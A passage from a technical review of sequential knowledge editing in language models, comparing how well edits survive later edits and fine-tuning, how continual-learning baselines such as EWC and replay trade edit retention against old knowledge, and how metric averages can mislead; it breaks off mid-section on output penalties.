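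The table shows edit success for Qwen3-VL 4B. DPO trains the model to prefer the correct answer over its own earlier mistake. One version of WISE uses text to decide whether a question concerns an edit, and the other uses images.

| Method | Single edits | Earliest quarter of the stream | Latest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the link between vision and language | 98.5% | 8.8% | 53.6% |
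| Fine-tuning the last language layer | 100.0% | 19.2% | 54.4% |
| DPO | 99.8% | 16.8% | 56.8% |
| WISE, text | 100.0% | 29.6% | 24.8% |
| WISE, images | 83.8% | 29.6% | 31.2% |

The first three methods have a large recency gap, which is good evidence of forgetting. (The stream in the table was probably 100 edits long. At 250, fine-tuning the last layer brought the average score close to zero, and the percentages here are all multiples of 0.8, as they would be with 25 edits per quarter in each of five runs.)

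Results differ on new photographs of the same subject, which the model had not seen during editing. After fine-tuning of the link between vision and language, success on these photographs was only 2.7% for the earliest edits and 5.6% for the latest. Forgetting can't explain most of this failure, because the method scored only 25.1% on new photographs even after a single edit. The model had mostly learned to recognise one image.

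WISE has no recency gap, plausibly because it forgot old edits and also became worse at learning new ones, which left both groups at about the same level. The first edit in a stream is the same as a single edit, and the text version succeeded every time on single edits, so at least the earliest edits probably worked when WISE made them. By the end of the stream, fewer than a third of the edits in the earliest quarter still held. Nikandrou and colleagues conclude that WISE's losses are consistent with interference among accumulated edits, but they go too far in also concluding that the losses do not come from forgetting.

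Following the same edits over time avoids this ambiguity. Xu, Lan and colleagues tested WISE's first 50 edits immediately after the 50th and again after 3,000 edits. Success had fallen by an average of 36% on the edits themselves and 33% on rewordings. A recency gap is therefore a sign of forgetting, but its absence doesn't rule forgetting out.

### When the edited model is trained on something else

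Edits also have to survive ordinary training. A company may correct a model's facts and then fine-tune it for a new task on unrelated data. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, edited several models and then trained them on 170,000 commonsense reasoning examples. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all parameters, with LoRA and its variant DoRA. The table shows edit success for 1,000 zsRE edits. It leaves out MEMIT on Llama 2, for which the paper prints the same figures under both zsRE and CounterFact.

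| Model and editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 81.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 45.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 51.5% | 24.4% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning removes the most edits on average, but on GPT-J it removed almost none. That may be because GPT-J learned relatively little from it. Unedited GPT-J averaged 37% on the new tasks after full fine-tuning, compared with 64% after LoRA.

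With MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, edit success rose after full fine-tuning, so some edits that had failed must have begun to work. For example, one edit was meant to change the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model answered "United States", but after further training it answered "English". Such gains can offset losses, so Cheng and colleagues also report an Edit Flip Ratio, the share of edits that worked before fine-tuning but failed afterwards. The denominator is the number of successful edits in their text, but the number of all edits in their formula. If 80 of 100 edits work and fine-tuning undoes 20, the ratio is 25% by the text and 20% by the formula.

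Some of the reported flip ratios contradict the reported success rates. For 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, success was 99.1% before LoRA and 94.3% afterwards, but the flip ratio was 22.4%. Only 0.9% of the edits had failed before LoRA, so even if all of those succeeded afterwards, the success rate should have been below 78%. The paper gives the same success criterion for both measures, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or based on a different criterion.

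Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared edited facts with facts the model had learned in its original training. They chose facts that GPT-2 XL already knew with some confidence, edited 50 of them and left 100 others unedited for comparison. They then fine-tuned the edited models on web text, factual statements, film reviews or instructions, after removing any text that mentioned the test facts' key words.

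The edited facts were generally less durable than the comparison facts. About 80% of the comparison facts were still correct after editing, and further training barely changed that. Retention of the edits fell by an amount that depended on the editor and the training data. Facts edited with ROME did worst after training on web text, reviews or instructions but best after training on factual statements. Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME ties a fact to the format of the statement used to edit it.

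One ROME edit changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. The table shows what the model answered as it trained on unrelated web text.

| Stage | Most probable answer | Probability of "Apple" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | Microsoft (0.258) | not in the top three |
| After the edit | Apple (0.992) | 0.992 |
| 0.4 passes through the training text | Apple (0.297) | 0.297 |
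| 0.8 passes | Intel (0.183) | 0.126 |
| 1.2 passes | Intel (0.170) | 0.049 |
| 1.6 passes | Intel (0.254) | not in the top three |

The model retained edited facts less well than the comparison facts, even though it gave the edited facts a probability of 99% immediately after the edit and the comparison facts only around 60% on average. Wen and Zhang found that when models lost an edit, they usually switched to another word of the same kind rather than returning to the old answer. Cheng and colleagues give a similar case in which an employee's workplace changed from Paris to Philadelphia with the edit and then to London with fine-tuning. Someone who relies on later training to remove a bad edit may therefore end up with a different wrong answer.

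The two studies seem to disagree about whether freezing the edited layers protects the edits. Wen and Zhang edited an early layer of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and then trained only the layers after the 40th. The edits lasted as well as the comparison facts. When they trained only five neighbouring layers at a time, retention was lowest when those five were centred on the edited layer.

Freezing the edited layers during fine-tuning also seems to have helped in Cheng and colleagues' study, although their reported figures for 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 suggest the opposite. They report edit success of 90.55% after fine-tuning all layers, 60.3% after freezing the edited layers, and 57.8% after training only the edited layers. But the 90.55% looks like a mistake, because the paper's main results give exactly that figure for GPT-2 XL with DoRA, and 56.9% for Llama 2. Compared with 56.9%, freezing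 the edited layers helped slightly. For 100 edits, edit success was 61% with all layers trained and 72% with the edited layers frozen. With that correction, the two studies agree that freezing helps but differ on how much. Wen and Zhang usually had a single edit to protect, while Cheng and colleagues had hundreds of edits spread over five layers.

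## How continual-learning baselines score on edits and on old knowledge

A continual-learning baseline fine-tunes a model on the edit stream, sometimes with a standard method for reducing forgetting, such as EWC or replay. In its best-known failure, edit retention is high because training has fitted the edited examples closely, but upstream retention falls well below the unedited model's.

The early evidence comes from three papers published in 2022 and 2023, which mostly tested models with 60 to 140 million parameters. In two of them, the baselines scored well on edits but poorly on old knowledge in at least some tests. The third found nearly the reverse, with fine-tuning forgetting most of its question-answering edits but keeping about 90% of the model's original accuracy.

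### Close fit to the edits, damage elsewhere

*Aging with GRACE* tests three baselines that each train a single layer. Plain fine-tuning corrects each mistake as it arrives, and the second baseline adds the EWC penalty. The replay baseline also periodically fine-tunes the original model on all past edits. It never replays upstream data, because the paper assumes the editor has no access to it.

One test uses a small T5 model trained to answer questions using Natural Questions. The edits cover 200 facts from zsRE, each phrased as a question in five ways. The score is F1, which gives partial credit to an answer that shares words with the correct one.

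Another test uses a BERT classifier that sorts US Supreme Court documents by topic. The experimenters trained it on cases from 1946 to 1982 after merging some topics, for example by labelling First Amendment cases as civil rights. They then edited the classifier on later cases labelled with the separate topics, so part of the task was to learn distinctions missing from the training data.

| Model | zsRE: upstream | zsRE: edits | Court documents: upstream | Court documents: edits |
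|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuning with replay of past edits | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The failure is clearest with replay on zsRE, where the model kept almost every edit but lost more than 60% of its upstream score. On the same dataset, EWC left edit retention unchanged and slightly lowered upstream retention.

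Results differed on the court documents, where plain fine-tuning lost nearly half of the upstream score and still got only about half of the edits right at the end. Replaying past edits improved both scores, although the replayed examples included no upstream data.

In the third test, GPT-2 XL had to learn corrections to biographies that GPT-3 had written. Each edit replaced a false sentence with the matching one from Wikipedia. GPT-2 XL at first assigned low probability even to the accurate sentences, so the experimenters trained it on those before editing. The table shows perplexity after 1,392 edits (lower is better).

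| Model | Web text (upstream) | Edited sentences | Sentences that were already accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 16.0 | 132.7 | 8.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,449.3 | 28.1 | 107.8 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 1,485.7 | 29.2 | 109.6 |
| Fine-tuning with replay of past edits | 2,394.3 | 35.3 | 195.8 |

Fine-tuning made the corrections much more probable, but it also raised perplexity on ordinary web text about ninetyfold and left the accurate sentences almost as improbable as the corrections had originally been. Replay did worse than fine-tuning on all three measures, including on the edits it had rehearsed, and the paper doesn't explain why.

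### Replay that includes upstream data

Lin and colleagues trained a BART model on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and then tested it over 100 steps of 64 questions each. After each step, they fine-tuned it on all of that step's mistakes together. The error rate they report for plain fine-tuning implies about 3,000 corrections in total, or roughly 30 per step, so the model was edited in small batches rather than one correction at a time.

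The replay methods draw on two memories, one holding the upstream training data and the other holding past mistakes. Each replay adds 32 stored examples to the new mistakes. The simplest method picks them at random. MaxLoss, a more selective method, makes a trial update on the new mistakes, measures the updated model's loss on a pool of stored examples, and replays those with the highest loss.

The table shows percentage accuracy at the end of the stream. The column for earlier questions gives Online Knowledge Retention, which also counts questions that needed no edit. "Unseen questions" come from the same datasets as the stream but never appear in it. The last row gives results for a model retrained on everything at once.

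| Method | Upstream | Earlier questions | Unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 80.3 | 36.1 | 31.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 66.2 | 77.7 | 48.9 |
| With a penalty on all parameter changes | 71.1 | 83.6 | 51.2 |
| With EWC | 68.6 | 85.7 | 53.3 |
| Random replay, every third step | 72.5 | 87.3 | 52.7 |
| Random replay, every step | 78.1 | 86.5 | 52.7 |
| MaxLoss replay, every step, 1,024 candidates | 80.7 | 91.0 | 50.8 |
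| Retrained offline | 83.8 | 93.8 | 56.2 |

Plain fine-tuning again gained on earlier questions (42 points) and lost on upstream data (14 points). Replay at every step removed most or all of the upstream loss. With random replay, replaying at every step instead of every third step added almost six points upstream but nothing on earlier questions, so the extra rehearsal mainly protected the original knowledge.

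MaxLoss's final upstream score was slightly higher than the unedited model's, but the difference is probably noise. Nearly all of the final upstream scores are exact multiples of 1/512, which suggests that each came from 512 answers, although the appendix describes averaging over 40 runs, which should have produced finer fractions. If each score did come from 512 answers, MaxLoss got two more right than the unedited model, whereas fine-tuning got 72 fewer.

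EWC helped with earlier questions much more than with upstream data, and its formula suggests why. As Lin and colleagues write it, the penalty at step $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{EWC}}(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{t-1}\frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}^{(j)}\big(\theta_t^i - \theta_{t-1}^i\big)^2$$

where $\theta_t^i$ is the $i$-th parameter after step $t$ and $F_{ii}^{(j)}$ estimates how much that parameter mattered at step $j$. The sum starts with the first step of the stream, so it protects parameters that mattered for earlier corrections. Nothing in it refers to SQuAD, and at the first step there is no penalty at all.

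The last column also helps show how much of the close fit is overfitting. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on unseen questions by almost 18 points, so the model learned something general about the new datasets. But the gap in accuracy between seen and unseen questions grew from 5 points for the unedited model to 29 after fine-tuning and 40 with MaxLoss. Much of the apparent retention therefore came from memorised answers, and replay increased that share.

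### Fine-tuning that forgets the edits instead

Huang and colleagues ran 20 separate streams of edits for each of two tasks. In the question-answering task, a BART model answers questions from zsRE. In the fact-checking task, a BERT model labels claims from FEVER as true or false. For each task, they took the original training data and the edits from the same dataset. The output penalty in the table discourages changes to the model's outputs on stored examples. The upstream columns give the Training and Test Retain Rates.

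| Task and method | Edits per stream | Edit retention | Upstream: training data | Upstream: test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, all layers | about 139 | 0.43 | 0.865 | 0.910 |
| zsRE, last layer | about 139 | 0.30 | 0.914 | 0.924 |
| zsRE, all layers, output penalty | about 139 | 0.39 | 0.889 | 0.925 |
| zsRE, all layers, output penalty | 2,821 | 0.14 | 0.936 | 0.974 |
| FEVER, all layers | about 63 | 0.83 | 0.968 | 0.994 |
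| FEVER, last layer | about 63 | 0.59 | 0.893 | 0.946 |
| FEVER, all layers, output penalty | about 63 | 0.49 | 0.998 | 1.011 |
| FEVER, all layers, output penalty | 1,250 | 0.16 | 0.998 | 1.002 |

On zsRE, fine-tuning lost most of the edits but only about a tenth of the original accuracy. The standard deviation of edit retention across the 20 streams was about 0.05 for the all-layer version, so an unlucky choice of questions can't explain the result.

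The long FEVER stream gives the clearest result. It has only two labels, so random guessing would get about half of the edits right. After 1,250 successful corrections, the model scored 0.16, which means it had gone back to its original mistake in most cases. Its accuracy on other data was also almost exactly what it had been before editing.

The output penalty probably contributed to this. In the short FEVER streams, it improved upstream accuracy but lowered edit retention from 0.83 to 0.49. The experimenters stored 40,000 examples and drew 512 at a time. Even if all 63 edits were among them, a draw would contain fewer than one edit on average, so the penalty protected almost only old knowledge. Whether a memory with more edits would have preserved both the edits and old knowledge is untested.

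### Why the three papers disagree

The next table compares plain fine-tuning scores across the question-answering experiments. The scores from Huang and colleagues are for the version that trained all layers.

| | *Aging with GRACE* | Lin and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | T5, 60 million parameters | BART, 139 million | BART, 139 million |
| Upstream data | Natural Questions | SQuAD | zsRE |
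| Source of edits | zsRE | mostly five other datasets | zsRE |
| Edits per stream | 1,000 | about 3,000, in 100 groups | about 139 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.00001 |
| Upstream score as a share of the unedited model's | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.87 (training), 0.91 (test) |
| Score on past edits or questions | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

As shares of the unedited model's score, the upstream results are fairly close. The real disagreement is about the edits.

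Stream length can't explain it. In the long zsRE stream, Huang and colleagues made about 20 times as many edits with the output penalty, and edit retention fell from 0.39 to 0.14. If longer streams lose more edits, the 1,000-edit stream in *Aging with GRACE* should have retained fewer than the 139-edit stream, and it retained almost twice as many. (Upstream accuracy didn't fall with length either. It was higher after the long stream.)

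Differences in scoring explain part of the gap. Huang and colleagues require an exact match, so the model starts at zero on the questions that need edits. With F1, the unedited T5 model already scored 0.31. Fine-tuning closed 74% of the distance from 0.31 to a perfect score, which is still much more than 43%. The figure from Lin and colleagues also includes questions that the model answered correctly before any edits.

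Several other explanations are plausible, but none of the three papers tests them:

- The T5 stream asks about each fact in five wordings. A later wording may refresh an earlier edit, which would be a form of replay built into the data.
- The T5 experiment used a learning rate 1,000 times higher than the BART one. Larger updates could fix the edits more firmly and do more damage upstream, though the model and the trained layers also differed.
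- Edits from the same dataset as the upstream data may protect upstream accuracy by serving as extra training. But fine-tuning on the court documents did great damage even though the task was the same.

There is some evidence that the type of task affects how many edits a model keeps. In one paper, fine-tuning all layers kept 83% of edits on FEVER and 43% on zsRE, but the two tasks also used different models and different numbers of edits.

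Replay may have opposite effects depending on what the memory contains. On zsRE, replaying past edits alone cut upstream retention from 0.56 to 0.27, while Lin and colleagues raised it from 66% to about 80% with upstream data in the memory. Replay plausibly protects whatever it repeats, but the two experiments also differ in almost everything else. Testing the explanation would require running one model on one stream with only edits in the memory, then only upstream data, then both. Lin and colleagues say that keeping two memories worked better than the usual design, but they report no scores for the usual design. Replaying edits alone also doesn't always hurt, as the improvement on the court documents shows.

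### Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters

These results could have been specific to small models. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the comparison on Llama 2 7B, using zsRE edits. Locality here means agreement with the unedited model.

| Baseline | Edits | Edit retention | Rewordings | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with an output penalty | 1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
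| Fine-tuning with an output penalty | 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.08 |

EWC is an extreme case of the familiar pattern of high edit success and poor retention. After 1,000 edits, the model still scored 0.76 on them and nearly as well on rewordings, so it had not just memorised the exact questions. But 92% of its answers to unrelated questions had changed, though some of the original answers may have been wrong. The results on Mistral 7B were almost identical.

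Most of that damage was there after a single edit, so it can't be forgetting that built up over a stream of edits. If this version of EWC protects only earlier edits, as the formula above does, it would have protected nothing during the first edit. The paper's main text doesn't give enough detail to tell whether it does.

Fine-tuning with the output penalty scored 0.19 on the edits after the stream, lower than the 0.36 that Llama 2 scored with no editing. The method had scored only 0.57 after a single edit, so part of the problem was that the model failed to learn some edits in the first place. In a separate test on corrected biographies, 600 edits with this method raised perplexity on the corrections from 27.4 to 69.2, while EWC lowered it to 4.6.

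*MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for plain fine-tuning on Llama 3 8B, with scores of 0.13 on the edits and 0.01 on locality after 1,000 edits. Its fine-tuning scores for Mistral match those in *WISE* to the last digit at every stream length. Both sets of scores probably come from the same runs, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence on Mistral.

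### Two scores in one average

*Aging with GRACE* ranks editors on zsRE and the court documents by the arithmetic mean of upstream retention $U$ and edit retention $E$. The harmonic mean is a common alternative that punishes imbalance:

$$A = \frac{U+E}{2}, \qquad H = \frac{2UE}{U+E}$$

The choice can change which methods look worthwhile. The table applies both to the zsRE scores and also includes two added-memory methods, GRACE and Defer. Defer trains one small network to determine when to override a layer and another to supply the replacement.

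| Model | Upstream | Edits | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.515 | 0.433 | – |
| Defer | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.515 | 0.433 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.690 | 0.666 | 24% |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.665 | 0.629 | 29% |
| Fine-tuning with replay of past edits | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.630 | 0.424 | 40% |
| GRACE | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.825 | 0.803 | 4% |

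Replay is clearly better than leaving the model alone by the arithmetic mean, but slightly worse by the harmonic mean. Whether replay is an improvement depends on what people will ask the model, so neither mean can be right for everyone.

Suppose a share $p$ of questions concerns edited facts and the rest resemble the upstream data. The expected score is then $pE + (1-p)U$. If the unedited model scores $U_0$ and $E_0$, editing pays off only when $p$ is greater than

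$$p^* = \frac{U_0 - U}{(U_0 - U) + (E - E_0)}$$

The last column gives the break-even share, which is the share of all questions that must be about the edited facts for fine-tuning to be worthwhile. It is about a quarter for fine-tuning the T5 model and 40% for replay. Using the arithmetic mean amounts to assuming that half of all questions are about the edited facts. For 1,000 corrections to a general question-answering model, the share is probably much smaller, in which case every fine-tuning baseline in the table would make the model worse overall.

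Lin and colleagues also average four scores, but only one measures upstream knowledge. The other three concern the stream: accuracy on earlier questions, on new ones as they arrive, and on unseen ones. Fine-tuning therefore averages 61.6 against the unedited model's 45.8, despite losing 14 points upstream. They chose each method's settings using the final value of this average and the rate of immediate corrections, which favoured learning the stream over keeping old knowledge.

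A missing score can distort an average too. In a test of facts about newly prominent people and things, Wang, Li and colleagues list averages of 0.39 for unedited GPT-J and 0.40 for EWC after 75 edits, which makes editing look slightly helpful. The EWC average covers three scores, including a locality of 0.18, but the unedited model's average covers only two because its locality is left blank. An unedited model agrees with itself perfectly, so its locality would be 1.00 and its average 0.59.

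The same correction changes the zsRE results for Llama 2. EWC averaged 0.51 after 1,000 edits. The unedited model would have averaged 0.57 if it scored 0.36 on rewordings as well as on the original questions.

### What to compare a baseline with

Comparison with the unedited model's scores can also reveal editors that have done nothing. On zsRE, Defer matches the unedited T5 model on both measures to two decimal places, almost certainly because it had stopped overriding the layer and the original model was answering every question. The model scored 0.31 on edit retention before any edits, so Defer's score of 0.31 is not evidence of even weak learning.

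On the court documents, Defer scored 0.33 upstream and 0.41 on the edits. *Aging with GRACE* says Defer had the highest upstream retention on this task, but the paper's table shows it below all three fine-tuning baselines and far below GRACE, which scored 0.81. Defer did have the highest upstream retention on zsRE, so the text may name the wrong dataset.

The same pattern appears in larger models. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues report that after 1,000 zsRE edits to Mistral 7B, Defer scores 0.40 on the edits, 0.39 on rewordings and 1.00 on locality. *WISE* reports that unedited Mistral scores 0.39 on these edits, so Defer had probably changed almost nothing. Yet the average of its three scores, 0.60, is far above the averages for fine-tuning (0.10), ROME (0.03) and MEMIT (0.03). Wang, Li and colleagues report 0.02, 0.02 and 0.67 for Defer in the same test on the same model, so its results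 also depend heavily on who implemented it.

The comparison is fair only if the unedited and edited models answer the same questions, and for the court documents they don't. The unedited classifier's 0.55 is its accuracy on all the later cases, while edit retention covers only the cases an editor had to correct. On the cases it got wrong, the unedited classifier's accuracy is zero by definition, so the 0.52 for fine-tuning is a gain, although it looks like a small loss in the table.

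Offline retraining shows what the same model could achieve if it didn't have to learn from a stream. Lin and colleagues collected all the mistakes the unedited model made across the stream, added a sample of upstream data, and fine-tuned the original model on everything together. It reached 83.8% upstream and 93.8% on the stream's questions, both higher than any method that learned step by step. The model could therefore retain the old knowledge and the corrections at once, so storing new answers did not require the 14-point loss seen with step-by-step fine-tuning.

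The retrained model is less useful as a reference for the overall average. One of the average's four parts is accuracy on new questions as they arrive, and the retrained model had already trained on the ones the unedited model got wrong. It scored 93.8% on that part, against 55.9% for MaxLoss. The overall averages are 81.9 for the retrained model and 69.6 for MaxLoss, a gap of 12 points, but the average gap on the other three parts is less than four points.

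## Why training on edits disturbs other answers

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss, and the loss for an edit depends only on that edit. If $x$ is the edited input and $y_1$ to $y_m$ are the tokens of the target answer, the usual loss is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log P_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

where $\theta$ are the parameters. For the Jordan edit, the loss falls as "baseball" becomes more probable after the edited prompt. Kobe Bryant's sport doesn't appear in the formula, so an update that also turns Bryant into a baseball player costs nothing, and both answers depend on many of the same parameters.

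### How a correction reaches another answer

Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. Jin and Ren derive how correcting one input changes the logits for another. Let $f(x)$ be the logits for input $x$, and $J(x)$ the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters. One step of gradient descent on an edited input $x_i$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the parameters by

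$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, J(x_i)^{\top} g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. (For cross-entropy, this is the model's probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the target token and 0 for all others.) If the step is small, the logits for another input $x_j$ change by about

$$\Delta f(x_j) \approx J(x_j)\,\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\Theta(x_j,x_i)\, g_i, \qquad \Theta(x_j,x_i) = J(x_j)J(x_i)^{\top}$$

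The matrix $\Theta(x_j,x_i)$ is zero if no parameter affects both sets of logits. The same formula applies to the edited input itself, with $\Theta(x_i,x_i)$. If that matrix has an inverse, combining the two equations removes $g_i$:

$$\Delta f(x_j) \approx \Theta(x_j,x_i)\,\Theta(x_i,x_i)^{-1}\,\Delta f(x_i)$$

(Two intermediate steps in the paper have the loss where its derivative should be, but the result is right.)

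The relation is easiest to see when training changes only the last layer and the answer is one token long. That layer multiplies a vector $h(x)$, the model's representation of the input, by a matrix to get the logits. The relation then becomes

$$\Delta f(x_j) = \frac{h(x_j)\cdot h(x_i)}{h(x_i)\cdot h(x_i)}\;\Delta f(x_i)$$

so the change in every logit carries over in the same proportion. Questions about Jordan's sport and Bryant's sport probably have similar representations, in which case most of the change would carry over. When training also changes deeper layers, the proportion can differ from token to token.

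### A correction that reversed an unrelated answer

Jin and Ren illustrate the relation with a question about public relations. FLAN-T5 was asked which of four options is not a type of research usable for evaluation, and it answered "Media release". The paper treats this answer as an error, though it looks right, since a media release isn't research. Fine-tuning changed the answer to "Behavior study". Afterwards, the model no longer classified two questions about losing weight quickly as duplicates. The table shows the logits for the first token of each answer.

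| Question | Token | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research methods | Behavior | −2.56 | −1.72 | +0.84 |
| Research methods | Media | −2.03 | −2.18 | −0.15 |
| Research methods | not | −6.05 | −9.43 | −3.38 |
| Research methods | duplicates | −6.24 | −10.02 | −3.78 |
| Losing weight | not | −2.30 | −2.56 | −0.26 |
| Losing weight | duplicates | −2.23 | −2.63 | −0.40 |

The correction only required "Behavior" to overtake "Media", but the largest changes were to "not" and "duplicates". Neither had a realistic chance of being the answer to the research question, so the changes had no visible effect there. But about 8% of the change in "not" and 11% of the change in "duplicates" carried over to the question about losing weight, where these were the two leading candidates. "Duplicates" had been ahead by 0.07, but it fell 0.14 more than "not" and ended up 0.07 behind.

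If both changes had carried over in the same proportion, that proportion would have had to exceed 17.5% to reverse the answer. The answer reversed because of the small difference between the two tokens and its very narrow lead. The same changes would not have reversed an answer with a lead of more than 0.14.

### Where the simple forecast fails

Calculating $\Theta$ for a whole language model takes too much computation, because every logit needs a separate backward pass. So Jin and Ren replaced it with a much smaller matrix, learned from examples, that treats every token in the vocabulary alike. They used this matrix to forecast which upstream examples a correction would make the model forget. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of forecasts that were right with the share of forgotten examples that were forecast.

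| Forecast based on | BART0, all layers trained | FLAN-T5 Large, all layers trained | FLAN-T5 Large, last layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often past corrections made the model forget the example | 55.8 | 48.4 | 60.0 |
| Logit changes, with the model's own representations | 43.3 | 12.7 | 68.4 |
| Logit changes, with learned representations | 57.2 | 40.9 | 61.1 |
| Learned similarity, without logits | 67.2 | 51.5 | 67.8 |

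When all layers were trained, the learned logit forecast did slightly better than the frequency baseline on BART0 but worse on FLAN-T5. Jin and Ren suggest that the simplified matrix cannot represent how FLAN-T5's logits change. The question about losing weight fits this explanation, because its two logits changed in different proportions. Even the best forecast for FLAN-T5 was only three points better than the frequency baseline, which is not based on what the model is learning. Much of the forgetting therefore seems to depend on how fragile the upstream answer already was.

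In a second paper, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) found a similar pattern after longer training. They fine-tuned OLMo models on each of 85 tasks and measured how much their performance worsened on about 140,000 upstream documents. The product of one number per task and one number per document explained more than half of the variation in this forgetting, and adding two more such products raised this to at least 69%.

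The first-order estimate, which multiplies the gradient of the loss on an upstream document by the actual change in the parameters, did much worse. Its correlation with forgetting was −0.003 for the 1-billion-parameter model. This may be because pre-training leaves the gradients on upstream data small, so the damage from a long training run depends mainly on curvature, meaning how quickly those gradients grow as the parameters move. The derivation explains how one small update can disturb another answer, but it is a poor predictor of what a full training run will damage.

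### Penalties on moving the parameters

The usual defence is to add a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{edit}} + \lambda R$$

where $R$ measures unwanted change and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The simplest choice is the L2 penalty, the squared distance from a reference copy of the parameters:

$$R_{\mathrm{L2}} = \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{\mathrm{ref},i})^2$$

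An L2 penalty needs no data, but it treats all parameters alike, so a weak penalty lets sensitive parameters move and a strong one blocks learning. The paper that introduced EWC, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, shows this on images of handwritten digits whose pixels are shuffled differently for each task. With an L2 penalty, the network forgot much less of the first task but couldn't learn the second properly.

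EWC instead weights each parameter by its importance to the old data:

$$R_{\mathrm{EWC}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log P_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the parameters after training on the old data, and $F_i$ estimates the curvature of the old loss along parameter $i$. If one parameter has an importance $F_i$ of 100 and another of 1, moving the first by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving the second by 1. EWC needs the old data once, to estimate $F_i$, and then stores only $\theta^*_i$ and $F_i$ for each parameter.

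If a piece of knowledge is missing from the sample used to estimate $F_i$, EWC protects it only by chance. EWC also ignores interactions between parameters. Suppose an old answer depends on the sum of 1,000 parameters and an edit moves each of them by the same small amount. The shifts add up, and the increase in the old loss is 1,000 times the increase estimated by the EWC penalty.

A recent descendant of EWC takes account of such interactions. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, set a limit on

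$$(\theta - \theta_0)^{\top} G\,(\theta - \theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original parameters and $G$ is a matrix of curvatures that includes the interactions, at least approximately. Before each update, the editor removes the part of the gradient that points in high-curvature directions. EWC's approximation assumes that the model starts at a minimum of the old loss, which is rarely true of large language models, and CrispEdit measures change in a way that avoids this assumption.

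Ikram and colleagues prefer a constraint to a penalty for two reasons. The penalty weight $\lambda$ is hard to tune, and the reference data is usually far larger than the set of edits, so including it in every training step would be slow. CrispEdit instead computes the curvature once and reuses it. General abilities fell by less than 1% on average, but the method depends on a reference dataset that represents what the model should keep.

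### Measuring from the previous step

In an edit stream, it matters a great deal which parameters serve as the reference. Lin and colleagues measure both their L2 and their EWC penalty from the model at the previous step. For L2, the formula is

$$R_{\mathrm{L2}}(t) = \sum_i \big(\theta_t^i - \theta_{t-1}^i\big)^2$$

A penalty measured from the previous step slows drift but never pulls the parameters back, because it is zero at the start of every step, however far the model has already drifted. Suppose the penalty is the square of the change, and each edit moves one parameter by 0.001 in the same direction. After 1,000 edits the parameter has moved by 1, but the penalties add up to only 0.001. A penalty measured from the original value would have reached 1 by the last edit. If the directions were random, the parameter would typically end up about 0.03 from its original value.

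The original EWC avoids this by keeping a penalty for each earlier task, anchored at the parameters the network had after learning that task. Lin and colleagues use a version that keeps a running total of the importance estimates but replaces the anchor with the latest parameters.

Their results are consistent with such drift. Upstream accuracy ended about 2 points below its average over the stream with the L2 penalty and about 5 points below with EWC, but about 3 points above with the best replay method. They didn't test a penalty with a fixed anchor, so other causes are possible.

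If a penalty uses the original parameters as a fixed anchor, it works against every earlier edit whenever the model learns a new one, because returning to those parameters would undo the edits.

### Penalties on outputs, and replay

A KL penalty limits changes in the model's answers instead of its parameters. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence on a set of stored inputs $u_1$ to $u_n$:

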